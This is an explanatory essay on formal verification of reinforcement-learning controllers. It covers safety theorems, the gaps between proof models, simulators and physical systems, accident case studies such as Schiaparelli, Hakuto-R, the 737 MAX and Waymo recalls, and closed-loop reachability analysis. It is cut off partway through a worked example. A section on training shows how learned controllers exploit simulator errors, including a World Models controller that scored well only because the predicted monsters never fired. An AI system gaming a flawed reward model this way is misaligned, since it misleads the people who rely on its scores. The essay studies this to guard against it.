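# Formal verification of reinforcement learning controllers in safety-critical systems, and the gap between models and physical systems

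## What a safety proof about a learned controller says

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A controller, which the machine-learning literature calls a policy, is a function that turns measurements, such as distance and speed, into actions, such as applying a braking force. It is usually a neural network. Engineers use reinforcement learning for cars, aircraft and robots when they can't write the right behaviour as a program but can write a score for it. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) describe this as the method's appeal, but note that raising the score gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

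Formal verification tries to provide such a guarantee by proving, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a system has a precisely stated property. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list operating system kernels, cryptographic protocols and the control software of drones among its successes. A self-driving car is harder to verify because much of its safety depends on how physical things, such as tires and road surfaces, behave.

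At each step of training, the controller receives the current state (for a car, perhaps position and speed) and outputs an action. The world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the result a number. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this process with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule P for the probability of each next state, a reward R, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The learning algorithm adjusts the controller to raise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

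Training a controller to maximize its expected total reward does not rule out crashes, because a sufficiently rare crash barely lowers the average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a small simulated cruise-control task in which an ordinary learner, after 100,000 training steps, still hit the car ahead from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states, all of them states from which a safe policy existed. That learner used a crude method, a table of expected rewards, and a modern neural network would surely do better. But the network's average reward alone would not show whether any starting states still led to a crash. Examining the network would not help much either, because large neural networks are generally opaque controllers, meaning that people cannot explain their decisions by inspecting them.

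The plant is the physical system being controlled and the surroundings that affect it, such as a car, its tyres, the road, the weather and the truck in front. Safety is a property of the closed loop, which is the controller and plant acting on each other over time. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for braking to help. Full braking is then the right action, but the car still crashes because the mistake happened seconds earlier. Marzari and colleagues add that a controller's actions determine which states it meets later, so a network that passes a check on every single decision can still reach an unsafe state after a long series of small errors.

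So the property has to concern whole runs of the loop. A safety property states precisely what must never happen. In the survey's notation, it requires that for every starting state s₀ in an allowed set X₀ and every time t ≥ 0, the state sₜ lies outside the set of unsafe states. The reachable set is the set of all states the loop can enter from X₀, and the property holds exactly when this set contains no unsafe state.

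Verifiers rarely compute the reachable set exactly. For sufficiently general systems that mix software with physics, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the reachable set but may be larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and most verifiers achieve soundness through over-approximation. Such a verifier can fail to prove that a safe controller is safe, because the unsafe states it finds may lie outside the reachable set. Only a counterexample, a concrete run of the model that violates the safety property, shows that the property is false.

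### Why not just test it?

Each test examines one run, so no finite number of tests can cover a car's infinitely many starting states. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* makes the usual distinction between black-box testing, which looks for failures, and formal verification, which aims to prove that there are none.

This distinction might still matter little in practice if enough testing made the leftover risk negligible. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a failure in any one mile, a fleet covers n miles without failure with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F),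 or about 3/F, which is 275 million miles for the 2013 death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the test that assumes a perfect record would need only 3.9 million miles for injuries.

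Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has nearly reached the smallest of the RAND mileage figures for deaths, with 271.3 million miles logged without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It counts 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles and found 68% fewer police-reported crashes. This is good evidence about safety, so it is out of date to cite the RAND figures as if road data could provide none.

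The RAND argument still holds for deaths, though. Waymo has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities and does not report them as a separate category. Its miles are also not failure-free. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (tucson.com, 2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit them. The human rate of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one, even though the robotaxi may well have done nothing wrong.

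More mileage would not solve every problem, either. Waymo pools miles from successive software releases because each release has too few on its own, so a result from the pooled data does not strictly apply to the version now on the road. The cities in the data have no appreciable snowfall, so more miles there would not show how the cars handle snow. Most of the evidence also arrived after the cars were already carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what could be established beforehand. In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by software), Fulton and Platzer conclude that testing remains important, but that verification reduces how much is needed by ruling out large classes of bad behaviour at design time.

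### The theorem

Platzer and his co-workers state their safety theorems in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems in which software acts in steps while physics runs on continuously. The standard form fits on one line:

`init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe`

Here `init` describes the allowed starting states, `ctrl` is the controller's choice of an action, and `plant` is a set of differential equations that describe how the state then changes for a while. The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that from any allowed starting state, the state stays safe however many times the controller and plant alternate.

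In a toy version from the same work, a car repeatedly chooses either to accelerate at a rate A or to coast. After each choice, its position p and speed v follow p′ = v and v′ = a, where a is A or 0. The theorem is that if the car's speed starts non-negative, it never becomes negative. This covers every sequence of choices and every length of time between them, which no set of test drives could.

As is typical, `ctrl` here permits more than one action. The proof establishes which actions are safe but not which of them is useful, so the controller learns to choose among them through reinforcement learning. A controller monitor can restrict it to these actions by checking that each proposed action is one the proof covers. A model monitor checks, while the system runs, that the last observed change of state is one the equations allow.

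A finite proof can cover an unlimited number of rounds by induction. It uses a condition, called a loop invariant, that implies safety, holds at the start, and still holds after a round of controller and plant if it held before. The condition therefore holds after any number of rounds. Verifiers that compute reachable sets use a similar step. In the definition that Kresse and colleagues use, if every state the loop can occupy after k + 1 steps is among those it could occupy after k steps, the loop will never reach a new state, so a safe result holds for all time.

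In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a highway car controlled by a neural network avoids collisions with neighbouring cars, however long the trip lasts and even if its reaction time varies. They checked the proof with the program KeYmaera X. The proof rests on assumptions listed in the slides for the same work: the other car's acceleration stays between fixed limits, the controlled car has a minimum braking strength, and at most a time T passes between control decisions. The theorem therefore does not apply if the car ahead brakes harder than its assumed limit.

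Proponents of the method are open about this. In the talk that accompanied the 2018 work, Fulton and Platzer begin their main theorem with "If the ODEs are accurate", where ODEs are the differential equations. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018) describes a mathematical correctness proof as the highest safety standard for such machines. Platzer hopes that machines can also recover when the expected outcome was not an accurate model of reality.

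### Simulator, proof model, plant

The word `plant` in the formula can mislead, because it stands for equations rather than the physical plant, which is a car on a road. Between the equations and the car there is often a piece of software that people also call "the model", so a separate name for each of the three helps avoid confusion.

The training simulator is the program in which the controller learned. In model-based reinforcement learning, the simulator is partly learned too. An algorithm fits a function to recorded data to predict the next state, and the controller trains on those predictions. Errors in the simulator, or in the learned dynamics that replace it, can produce a bad controller, but they do not affect the validity of the safety proof.

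The proof model is the set of equations and assumptions that the proof uses to describe the plant, the sensors and the surroundings. It is usually much simpler than a good simulator because, as Fulton and Platzer (2018) explain, detailed physical models are expensive to develop and often intractable to verify. An error in the proof model doesn't change the controller, but it means the proof no longer guarantees that the physical system is safe.

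A controller trained in a poor simulator can therefore be provably safe for an accurate proof model, though it may drive badly. If the proof model is inaccurate, the proof can be worthless however good the simulator was. The slides on the highway car use the heading "Model2Sim Gap" for a mismatch between the proof model and the simulator, which arises before any physical car is involved.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a model or simulator and how it behaves physically. A proof requires a more specific property called conformance, meaning that the model's possible behaviours must include all those of the physical system. The model may also include behaviours that never happen, though this makes the controller more conservative.

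Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the differential equations in a proof model are often assumptions about how the world behaves, and that engineers derive the control logic from those equations and the safety property. An error in the equations therefore affects the control logic, such as the rule for when to brake, as well as the proof.

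### A car that brakes at 27 metres

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its engineers assume that full braking slows it by 8 m/s every second. The controller computes a new action every 0.1 s, which is its reaction time. In the worst case, the car passes the braking point just after one computation and travels 20 × 0.1 = 2 m at full speed before the next. The braking distance from speed v at deceleration b is v²/(2b), which here is 400/16 = 25 m. The car therefore needs 27 m to stop.

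Suppose the learned controller holds 20 m/s while the obstacle is more than 27 m away and brakes fully at 27 m or less. Whether a given network does this for all inputs is a separate problem with its own methods. Let d be the distance to the obstacle. The invariant is d ≥ v²/16, which means the car always has room to stop. It holds at the start if the car starts at least 27 m away. If the controller holds the speed, d was above 27 m, so more than the required 25 m remain at the next computation. If it brakes, d and v²/16 both decrease at v metres per second, so the inequality still holds. Since v²/16 is never negative, d never drops below zero, and it can reach zero only when v is zero. This proves that a car starting 27 m or more away may stop touching the obstacle but never hits it.

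Suppose rain now limits braking to 5 m/s². The car needs 2 + 400/10 = 42 m to stop, but the controller still brakes at 27 m, and in the worst case 25 m are left when braking starts. Then v² = 400 − 2 × 5 × 25 = 150 at the obstacle, so the car hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. Each step of the proof is still valid, but its premise, b = 8, is false on this road.

The guarantee can fail completely when the premise is only slightly wrong. If the deceleration is 7 m/s² rather than the assumed 8 m/s², the same calculation gives v² = 50, which means an impact at about 7 m/s (25 km/h) instead of a stop in time.

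A thousand test stops on a dry track would have missed this as well. One stop on a wet track would have found it, and no further reasoning from b = 8 ever could. But someone has to think of wetting the track. In a training simulator the grip of the tyres may be one parameter among hundreds, and in the trained network it is nowhere that anyone can point to. In the theorem it is a number that a reader can question and an engineer can measure. If the answer is 5, a new proof moves the braking point to 42 m, and the car is safe on both roads. (Assuming the worst about everything is not a way out: at 1 m/s², which is about what ice might allow, the braking point would be 202 m, and the car would be little use in a town.)

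The thesis to test is that verification matters for two reasons. It can prove that a property holds for all runs, which testing cannot do, and it requires the premises to be stated explicitly, so people can check them. A computer can check the mathematical proof, but the premises are checked only if someone measures the physical system, such as the road a car drives on.

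## How differences between model and physical system cause accidents

A false assumption about the physical system causes harm only through the control software's actions. The software uses the assumption to estimate the current state or predict the next one, then takes an action that would be right if the assumption were true. Accident investigations let outsiders trace these steps. Most of the differences that investigators find between the model and the physical system are of five kinds: wrong parameter values, motions and delays missing from the model, sensor readings that the model rules out, people and vehicles that behave unexpectedly, and operation outside the intended conditions.

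Most of the best-documented accidents involve conventional, hand-written software. These accidents are still good evidence about the physical half of the closed loop, because a parachute or a broken sensor behaves the same way whatever kind of controller is on board. But the accidents can't show how often learned controllers fail, and learning adds problems that hand-written software doesn't have.

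### Wrong parameters

On 19 October 2016, Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, hit Mars at about 150 m/s (540 km/h). Its guidance software was conventional. In *ExoMars 2016*, ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), traced the crash to how long a warning flag stayed on.

The lander carried a unit that measured how fast it was rotating, and its software added up the measurements to track which way the lander was pointing. If the lander turned too fast for the unit to measure, the unit raised a flag, and while the flag was on, the software assumed a steady rotation at the highest measurable rate. The engineers expected the flag to stay on for 15 milliseconds, but when the parachute opened, it stayed on for much longer. The lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, while the software added up a steady turn in one direction. The resulting error was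 about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

The duration matters because an assumed steady turn at 150 degrees per second adds about 2 degrees in 15 milliseconds, but 165 degrees in 1.1 seconds. ESA's simulations before the flight had produced even higher rotation rates.

A radar then measured the distance to the ground, and the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt to get an altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so the computed altitude for a lander 3.7 km above the ground is about −3.6 km. No check rejected a negative altitude. The software released the parachute, fired the braking engines for three seconds and switched them off at a height of about 3.7 km, and the lander fell for the remaining 34 seconds.

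A proof that this landing was safe would have had to assume that the flag stays on for at most 15 milliseconds. The engineers could easily have stated this premise, since they already believed it. A bench test would have shown that it was false, but nobody tested the unit beyond its measuring range after delivery. The main contractor also wrote the unit's mathematical model for the simulations, a job the board thought the supplier should have done. A list of premises is best at exposing errors like this one, where the premise is a single number, as with the braking strength in the earlier example.

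The inquiry board added that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have found the other causes. A successful run is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions behind it were correct.

### Omitted dynamics and delays

The flag came on only because the lander rotated faster than its unit could measure, which the engineers had not expected because their model of the parachute was incomplete. When a parachute opens at supersonic speed, its open area at first grows and shrinks, which varies the pull on the lander and makes it swing. ESA's simulator contained an elaborate parachute model, but it left out these area oscillations. The board found that the oscillations alone could explain the fast rotation. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the same descent with a better parachute model, the rotation exceeded the unit's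 range in a substantial number of runs.

ESA had checked the descent by Monte Carlo simulation, running a simulator many times with randomly varied parameters. This method accounts for uncertainty in the model's parameters, but no number of runs can reveal a motion that the equations leave out. A formal proof from the same equations would have had the same defect. It could have derived, with every step correct, that the rotation stays within the unit's range.

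A proof would have helped only if it had taken the limit on rotation as a premise instead of deriving it from the parachute model. The premise would have been that the rotation rate never exceeds the highest rate the unit can measure. Someone who had never heard of area oscillations could have written that down and asked what evidence there was for it. There was evidence against it. NASA had seen such violent motion in flight and in wind tunnels, and the board concluded that rotation beyond the unit's range was to be expected. It therefore seems fair to say that somebody should have stated this premise and doubted it.

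An assumption has to be tested under the right conditions. ESA had cancelled a subsonic high-altitude drop test, but the board concluded that the test would not have exposed the problem, because these forces grow steeply above Mach 1.4 and the parachute opened at about Mach 2. A good result might even have raised confidence in the wrong model.

The same difficulty arises in laboratory tests, where it does less harm. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's developers wrote down 20 requirements, covering matters such as where the gripper touches the target and how much force it applies. Some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical test bed.

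Omitting a delay from the model can cause accidents in the same way. If the brakes of the car in the earlier example responded 0.2 s later than the proof model assumes, the car would travel another 4 m at full speed and hit the obstacle at 8 m/s. The deadliest documented error about a delay concerned pilots and is discussed below with the other errors about people.

### Sensor readings that the model rules out

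The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R, on 26 April 2023 because of a rule its engineers had added for robustness. The lander's conventional software compared the measured altitude with its own running estimate. A rule of this kind accepts the measurement h only when |h − ĥ| ≤ δ, where ĥ is the estimate and δ is a tolerance, and otherwise treats the sensor as faulty.

According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The measurement was correct, but it differed from the software's estimate by more than the tolerance, so the software stopped using the sensor. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s in an upright position, as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface when its estimated altitude reached zero. It descended slowly until its fuel ran out and then fell. A fall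 from 5 km in lunar gravity ends at about 127 m/s.

The false premise was that a large disagreement always means a faulty sensor. This holds only if the ground along the flight path never rises or falls abruptly by more than the tolerance, which anyone with an elevation map of the route could have checked. Nobody caught the error partly because ispace changed the landing site after a design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. The premise may well have been true of the old route. It was reasonable to expect someone to write it down, because changing the site would then have been a reason to check it again.

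Schiaparelli's software also detected a disagreement between its radar readings and its own estimates, which lasted more than five seconds. Its designers had considered only radar faults as a possible cause. Because the lander could not land without radar, the software used the radar readings anyway, which were correct, but combined them with a wrong estimate of the lander's tilt. The other lander discarded its correct measurements, but both crashed because their engineers had assumed that the internal estimate was right.

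The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, fails to detect when fog or other poor visibility degrades what its cameras can see. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. That step could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026). NHTSA's questions to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concern whether the software detects the problem and alerts the driver in time to respond.

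A safety proof for such a car would have to assume that whenever visibility is too poor for the cameras, the software detects this early enough for a person to take over. Ordinary fog can make visibility this poor. The assumption is hard to verify because the software has to use the degraded images themselves to recognize that they lack information. Tesla uses neural networks in this software, but the investigation is still open and NHTSA has not attributed the crashes to learning.

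### People and other vehicles

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function named MCAS that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS was conventional software with a fixed trigger. If the pilots countered the movement with a switch and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

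According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognize an unintended movement, act immediately to relieve the force on their controls, and follow memorized procedures. On this basis, Boeing classified the failure as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the design requirements are.

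On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, the crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the other sensor's reading. The crew appear to have disconnected the electric motor that moves the tail, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already far out of balance. They seem to have reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

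Boeing had tested its assumptions with pilots in a flight simulator, but the engineers simulated only the tail movement that MCAS would cause. They did not simulate the sensor failure that triggered the movement. On the real flights, that failure also set off a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once affect pilots. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, found the right switches after several unwanted tail movements, and landed safely. The safety assessment had assumed a fixed response to this failure, but crews responded differently.

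This case suggests that stating a premise does not ensure that anyone checks it. Boeing had written its premise down, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed it, and the FAA approved the result. But according to a CBS News report on a congressional investigation, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the failure, when Boeing had assumed about four. The pilot found the condition "catastrophic". Six internal reports over several years recorded the outcome, but the FAA and the airlines never learned of it.

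A proof would have needed a more specific premise, that pilots respond within four seconds even while the same fault is setting off other alarms. Boeing's engineers could have been expected to write that premise, since they knew which alarms a broken sensor sets off. But a company using formal methods only has to state some response time in the premise, and it can still ignore a measurement that contradicts it.

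Road vehicles raise a different difficulty because they have to predict how other road users will move. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo explains in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different directions. The company updated the software on its whole fleet within about a month of the collisions.

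The second collision shows that cars with the same software share its mistakes, whereas two human drivers who meet the same odd vehicle judge it more or less independently. An estimate that treats collisions in a fleet as independent events will therefore be too low for situations that the model gets wrong.

Waymo has not said whether the part of the software that made the prediction was learned. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), covers 444 vehicles and lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported".

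The premise that failed was probably something like "vehicles travel roughly in the direction their wheels and bodies suggest", although Waymo has not put it in those words. Hardly anyone would think to add an exception for a vehicle being towed backwards at an angle, and no engineer could list every such exception. The safety proof for the highway car in the previous section used a better kind of premise, a limit on how hard other cars accelerate or brake. If such a limit applies to acceleration in every direction, it covers towed vehicles even if nobody thought of them.

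Allowing for a wider range of movements by other vehicles makes a controller more cautious. If another vehicle can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, then after t seconds it can be anywhere within ½ × 8 × t² metres of where it would have been at constant velocity. After one second that is 4 m, slightly more than the width of an American motorway lane. A car that had to stay clear of all those positions could hardly ever overtake. Proofs about traffic therefore need tighter assumptions, but each tightening brings back the risk that a real vehicle, such as a tow truck, will move in a way the model excludes.

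People inside a car are also part of the controller's environment. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, ran into a house at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but AP reported that the NTSB found the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The software therefore appears not to have caused the crash. The crash is still relevant to verification, because a proof about a closed loop assumes that the machine carries out the controller's actions, and that assumption fails whenever someone in the car presses a pedal. It also shows that the first account of such a crash is not enough to count it as evidence for or against a controller.

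### Operation outside the intended conditions

Sometimes a model's equations are each accurate for the conditions in which engineers tested them, but the machine encounters different conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

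The car's perception worked, at least in part. The failure was in its response, because slowing down helps on a wet road but not in water deep enough to carry a car. A proof of safe driving would have had to assume that the tyres stay in contact with the road, or that the car never enters water above a certain depth. Floods are common enough that an engineer could be expected to state one of these assumptions. Waymo first responded by restricting driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooded high-speed roads, which in effect enforced such an assumption. This leaves the model unchanged and keeps the cars within the conditions for which it holds, but it adds the assumption that Waymo can tell where and when floods are likely.

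A second recall in 2026 is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that may enter construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. The filing gives two possible reasons. If the car doesn't recognize the zone, its model of the surroundings is wrong. If it recognizes the zone but gives too much weight to avoiding other hazards, the model may be accurate and the priorities wrong. A better model would not fix the priorities, although a verifier might catch the problem if the safety property forbade entering construction zones. The filings do not attribute the behaviour in either 2026 case to a learned component.

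The incident most likely to involve a controller trained by reinforcement learning has the weakest evidence. A video that spread in July 2025 showed a Unitree H1, a 1.8 m, 47 kg humanoid robot, thrashing while it hung from a crane, until the whole apparatus fell over and narrowly missed the people beside it. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reported that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some people suspected a publicity stunt. Cix Liv of the robot-fighting company REK, who posted the video, said the technical reason was that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground".

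Liv's word "policy" suggests that the controller was learned, and MYBOTSHOP's *H1 User Manual* mentions research that uses reinforcement learning to move controllers from simulation to humanoid robots, but neither proves that this one was learned. If Liv's account is right, the controller probably relied on an unstated assumption that at least one foot is on the ground or will be within a fraction of a second. A walking controller corrects the body's tilt by pushing a foot against the floor. When both feet are in the air, the push moves only the leg, so the tilt remains and the controller keeps correcting. An engineer writing equations for a walking robot has to state an assumption about ground contact because the force from the floor is one of the terms, but someone training a controller in a simulator does not have to, because the simulated robot always starts on a floor.

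### How far this bears on learned controllers

If ESA had trained Schiaparelli's controller by reinforcement learning, it would naturally have used its own simulator, which according to Tolker-Nielsen was the only tool that could check the whole descent beforehand. The simulator did not include area oscillations, so the controller would have had little practice with violent swinging. If the controller had received its altitude from the same estimation software, it would also have received the same negative altitude.

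A learned controller might have done better with direct access to all the sensors. The board thought that the lander had enough information to reach the ground safely even after its tilt estimate went wrong, for instance by recalculating the tilt from radar data. Training can produce such uses of redundant sensors only if the simulated runs include faults that make them worthwhile. The relevant fault would have been rare or absent in ESA's simulator.

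The short list of accidents with learned controllers also does not show that these controllers are safe. Governments investigate airliner crashes and publish their findings, and space agencies and listed companies have reasons to explain lost landers, but when a robot falls over in a workshop, there is at most a video of it.

### Training exploits errors in the simulator

Reinforcement learning in effect searches for errors in the simulator, whereas hand-written control software can suffer from such errors but does not search for them. Let J(π) be the true expected reward of a controller π on the physical system, and e(π) the amount by which the simulator overestimates that reward. Training looks for the controller with the highest J(π) + e(π). A controller can therefore score well because J(π) is high or because e(π) is high, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

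Suppose 1,000 controllers all have a true reward of 100, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 1,000 such errors is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the controller with the best score will show a reward of about 116 instead of 100. The simulator's average error over all 1,000 is close to zero, so it would appear accurate in a test on randomly chosen controllers. Real training tries far more candidates and moves step by step towards higher scores, so it tends to arrive at a controller whose reward is greatly overestimated if there is one within reach.

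In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller in a learned model of a computer game and then tested it in the actual game. The game was a simplified version of Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network on recordings of play to predict what happens next, then trained a small controller to maximize its score entirely inside the network's predictions. With the randomness of the predictions set very low, the controller averaged 2,086 in the predicted game and 193 in the actual one, where a player making random moves averaged 210. At this setting, the predicted monsters failed to shoot fireballs, so the controller never had to learn to dodge them.

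Ha and Schmidhuber then made the predicted game more random, and therefore harder, and trained a controller in it. The new controller's score in the predicted game dropped to 918, but its score in the actual game rose to 1,092, more than five times that of the previous controller. Both games are software, so the experiment did not test the effects of friction or motors. But a training simulator relates to a physical machine as the predicted game does to the actual one.

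A proof that the first controller survives, say, 2,000 steps of the predicted game from some set of starting states might well have been correct, but it would have been worthless in the actual game. The proof model therefore shouldn't just be a copy of the training simulator. If the two come from different sources, a controller that relies on a flaw in the simulator has a fair chance of failing verification. This protection weakens when engineers repeatedly retrain a controller until the verifier accepts it, because training then also favours controllers that benefit from errors in the proof model.

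When the simulator is itself a learned network, its errors are also likely to be in states that a new controller will reach. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, train such a network by minimizing the average squared error of its predictions over the recorded changes of state. States that the machine rarely visited during recording hardly affect this average, so the model can be badly wrong there and still have a small average error. A new controller that behaves differently from the one used in recording will move the machine towards those states. Gupta and Hwang say the learned model may be inaccurate because of this sampling bias, and they add an allowance for error to the model before verification.

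### Actions in states the network never met

Conventional programs often contain explicit limits, such as a check that altitude is positive, which Schiaparelli's designers could have added in one line of code. A neural network computes an output for any input of the right size, including states unlike anything in its training. Unless its designers add a separate output to flag unfamiliar states, its actions in those states look the same as any others.

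Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel gave a well-known example of misplaced confidence in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017). They fed random noise to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. With no evidence for any digit, the network should have given each of the ten a probability of about 10%, but its top digit averaged 91%. This network only classified images and did not control anything. Its confidence was usually higher still on genuine digits, so a threshold could pick out much of the unfamiliar input. Such a threshold is useful as an alarm but guarantees nothing, since some unfamiliar inputs will pass it.

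For a controller, the analogue of misplaced confidence is an extreme action, and simple mathematics suggests why it should be common. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means that far enough along any straight line of inputs, its output has the form a + bt, where t is the distance travelled. Designers often put this output through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent to keep the action between −1 (say, full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the action is 0.46 at t = 1 and 0.995 at t = 6. Unless b is zero, the action approaches one of its two limits as the state becomes more unusual. The sign of b determines whether the controller brakes or accelerates, and training does not ensure that the sign is right so far from the training data.

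One would expect a walking controller in this condition to make the robot's limbs thrash, but the Unitree video is too poorly documented to confirm this.

Finding the false assumption after an accident is also harder with a learned controller. Tolker-Nielsen could identify the 15 milliseconds, and ispace could identify the rule that rejected its altimeter, because people had put both there deliberately and could look them up. A network trained in a simulator with the same errors would contain neither. Its weights would only reflect that long flags and 3 km cliffs never occurred in training, and investigators would have to discover this by testing the network on one situation after another. If someone had kept a record of what the simulator contained, they could look that up, but not which of its thousands of details the controller depended on.

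## How a neural network controller is verified together with its plant

A verifier calculates limits on the actions the network can output. It can do this from the network's weights alone, without explaining why the network chooses an action. Combining these limits with the plant's equations over many control steps is harder, because a loose limit at one step loosens the limits at every later step.

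The usual method is closed-loop reachability analysis. It starts from a set of states, most often a box, in which each quantity lies between a lower and an upper limit. In a standard cruise-control test, for instance, the controlled car starts 10 to 11 m along the road at 30.0 to 30.2 m/s, and the car ahead starts at 90 to 110 m. The verifier then works through a cycle:

1. It calculates a range that contains every action the network can output for a state in the box.
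2. It puts the box and the range of actions into the plant's equations, which gives a new set containing every state the loop can occupy one control step later.
3. It checks whether the new set overlaps the unsafe set.
4. If there is no overlap, it takes the new set as its starting set and begins again, until it has covered the required time.

The method is sound only if each new set is an over-approximation. Between two control steps the plant keeps moving while the action stays the same, so the verifier also has to enclose all the states along the way. Otherwise a car in the model could pass through an obstacle between two checks.

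### A controller with one neuron

Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller is u = −ReLU(x), and the plant follows x⁺ = x + 0.5u, where x⁺ is the state one step later. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common type of neuron that replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves other inputs unchanged. The initial state can be anywhere in [1, 2], and states below 0.2 are unsafe.

The simplest method treats each quantity as a separate interval. ReLU(x) lies in [1, 2], so u lies in [−2, −1] and 0.5u lies in [−1, −0.5]. Adding the lowest values of x and 0.5u gives 1 − 1 = 0, and adding the highest gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the next state lies in [0, 1.5]. Part of this interval is below 0.2, so the check is inconclusive.

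The controller is in fact safe for this step. For positive x, the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies in [0.5, 1]. The interval method got 0 because it did not track the link between the state and the action. It combined x = 1 with u = −2, although the controller outputs −2 only when x is 2.

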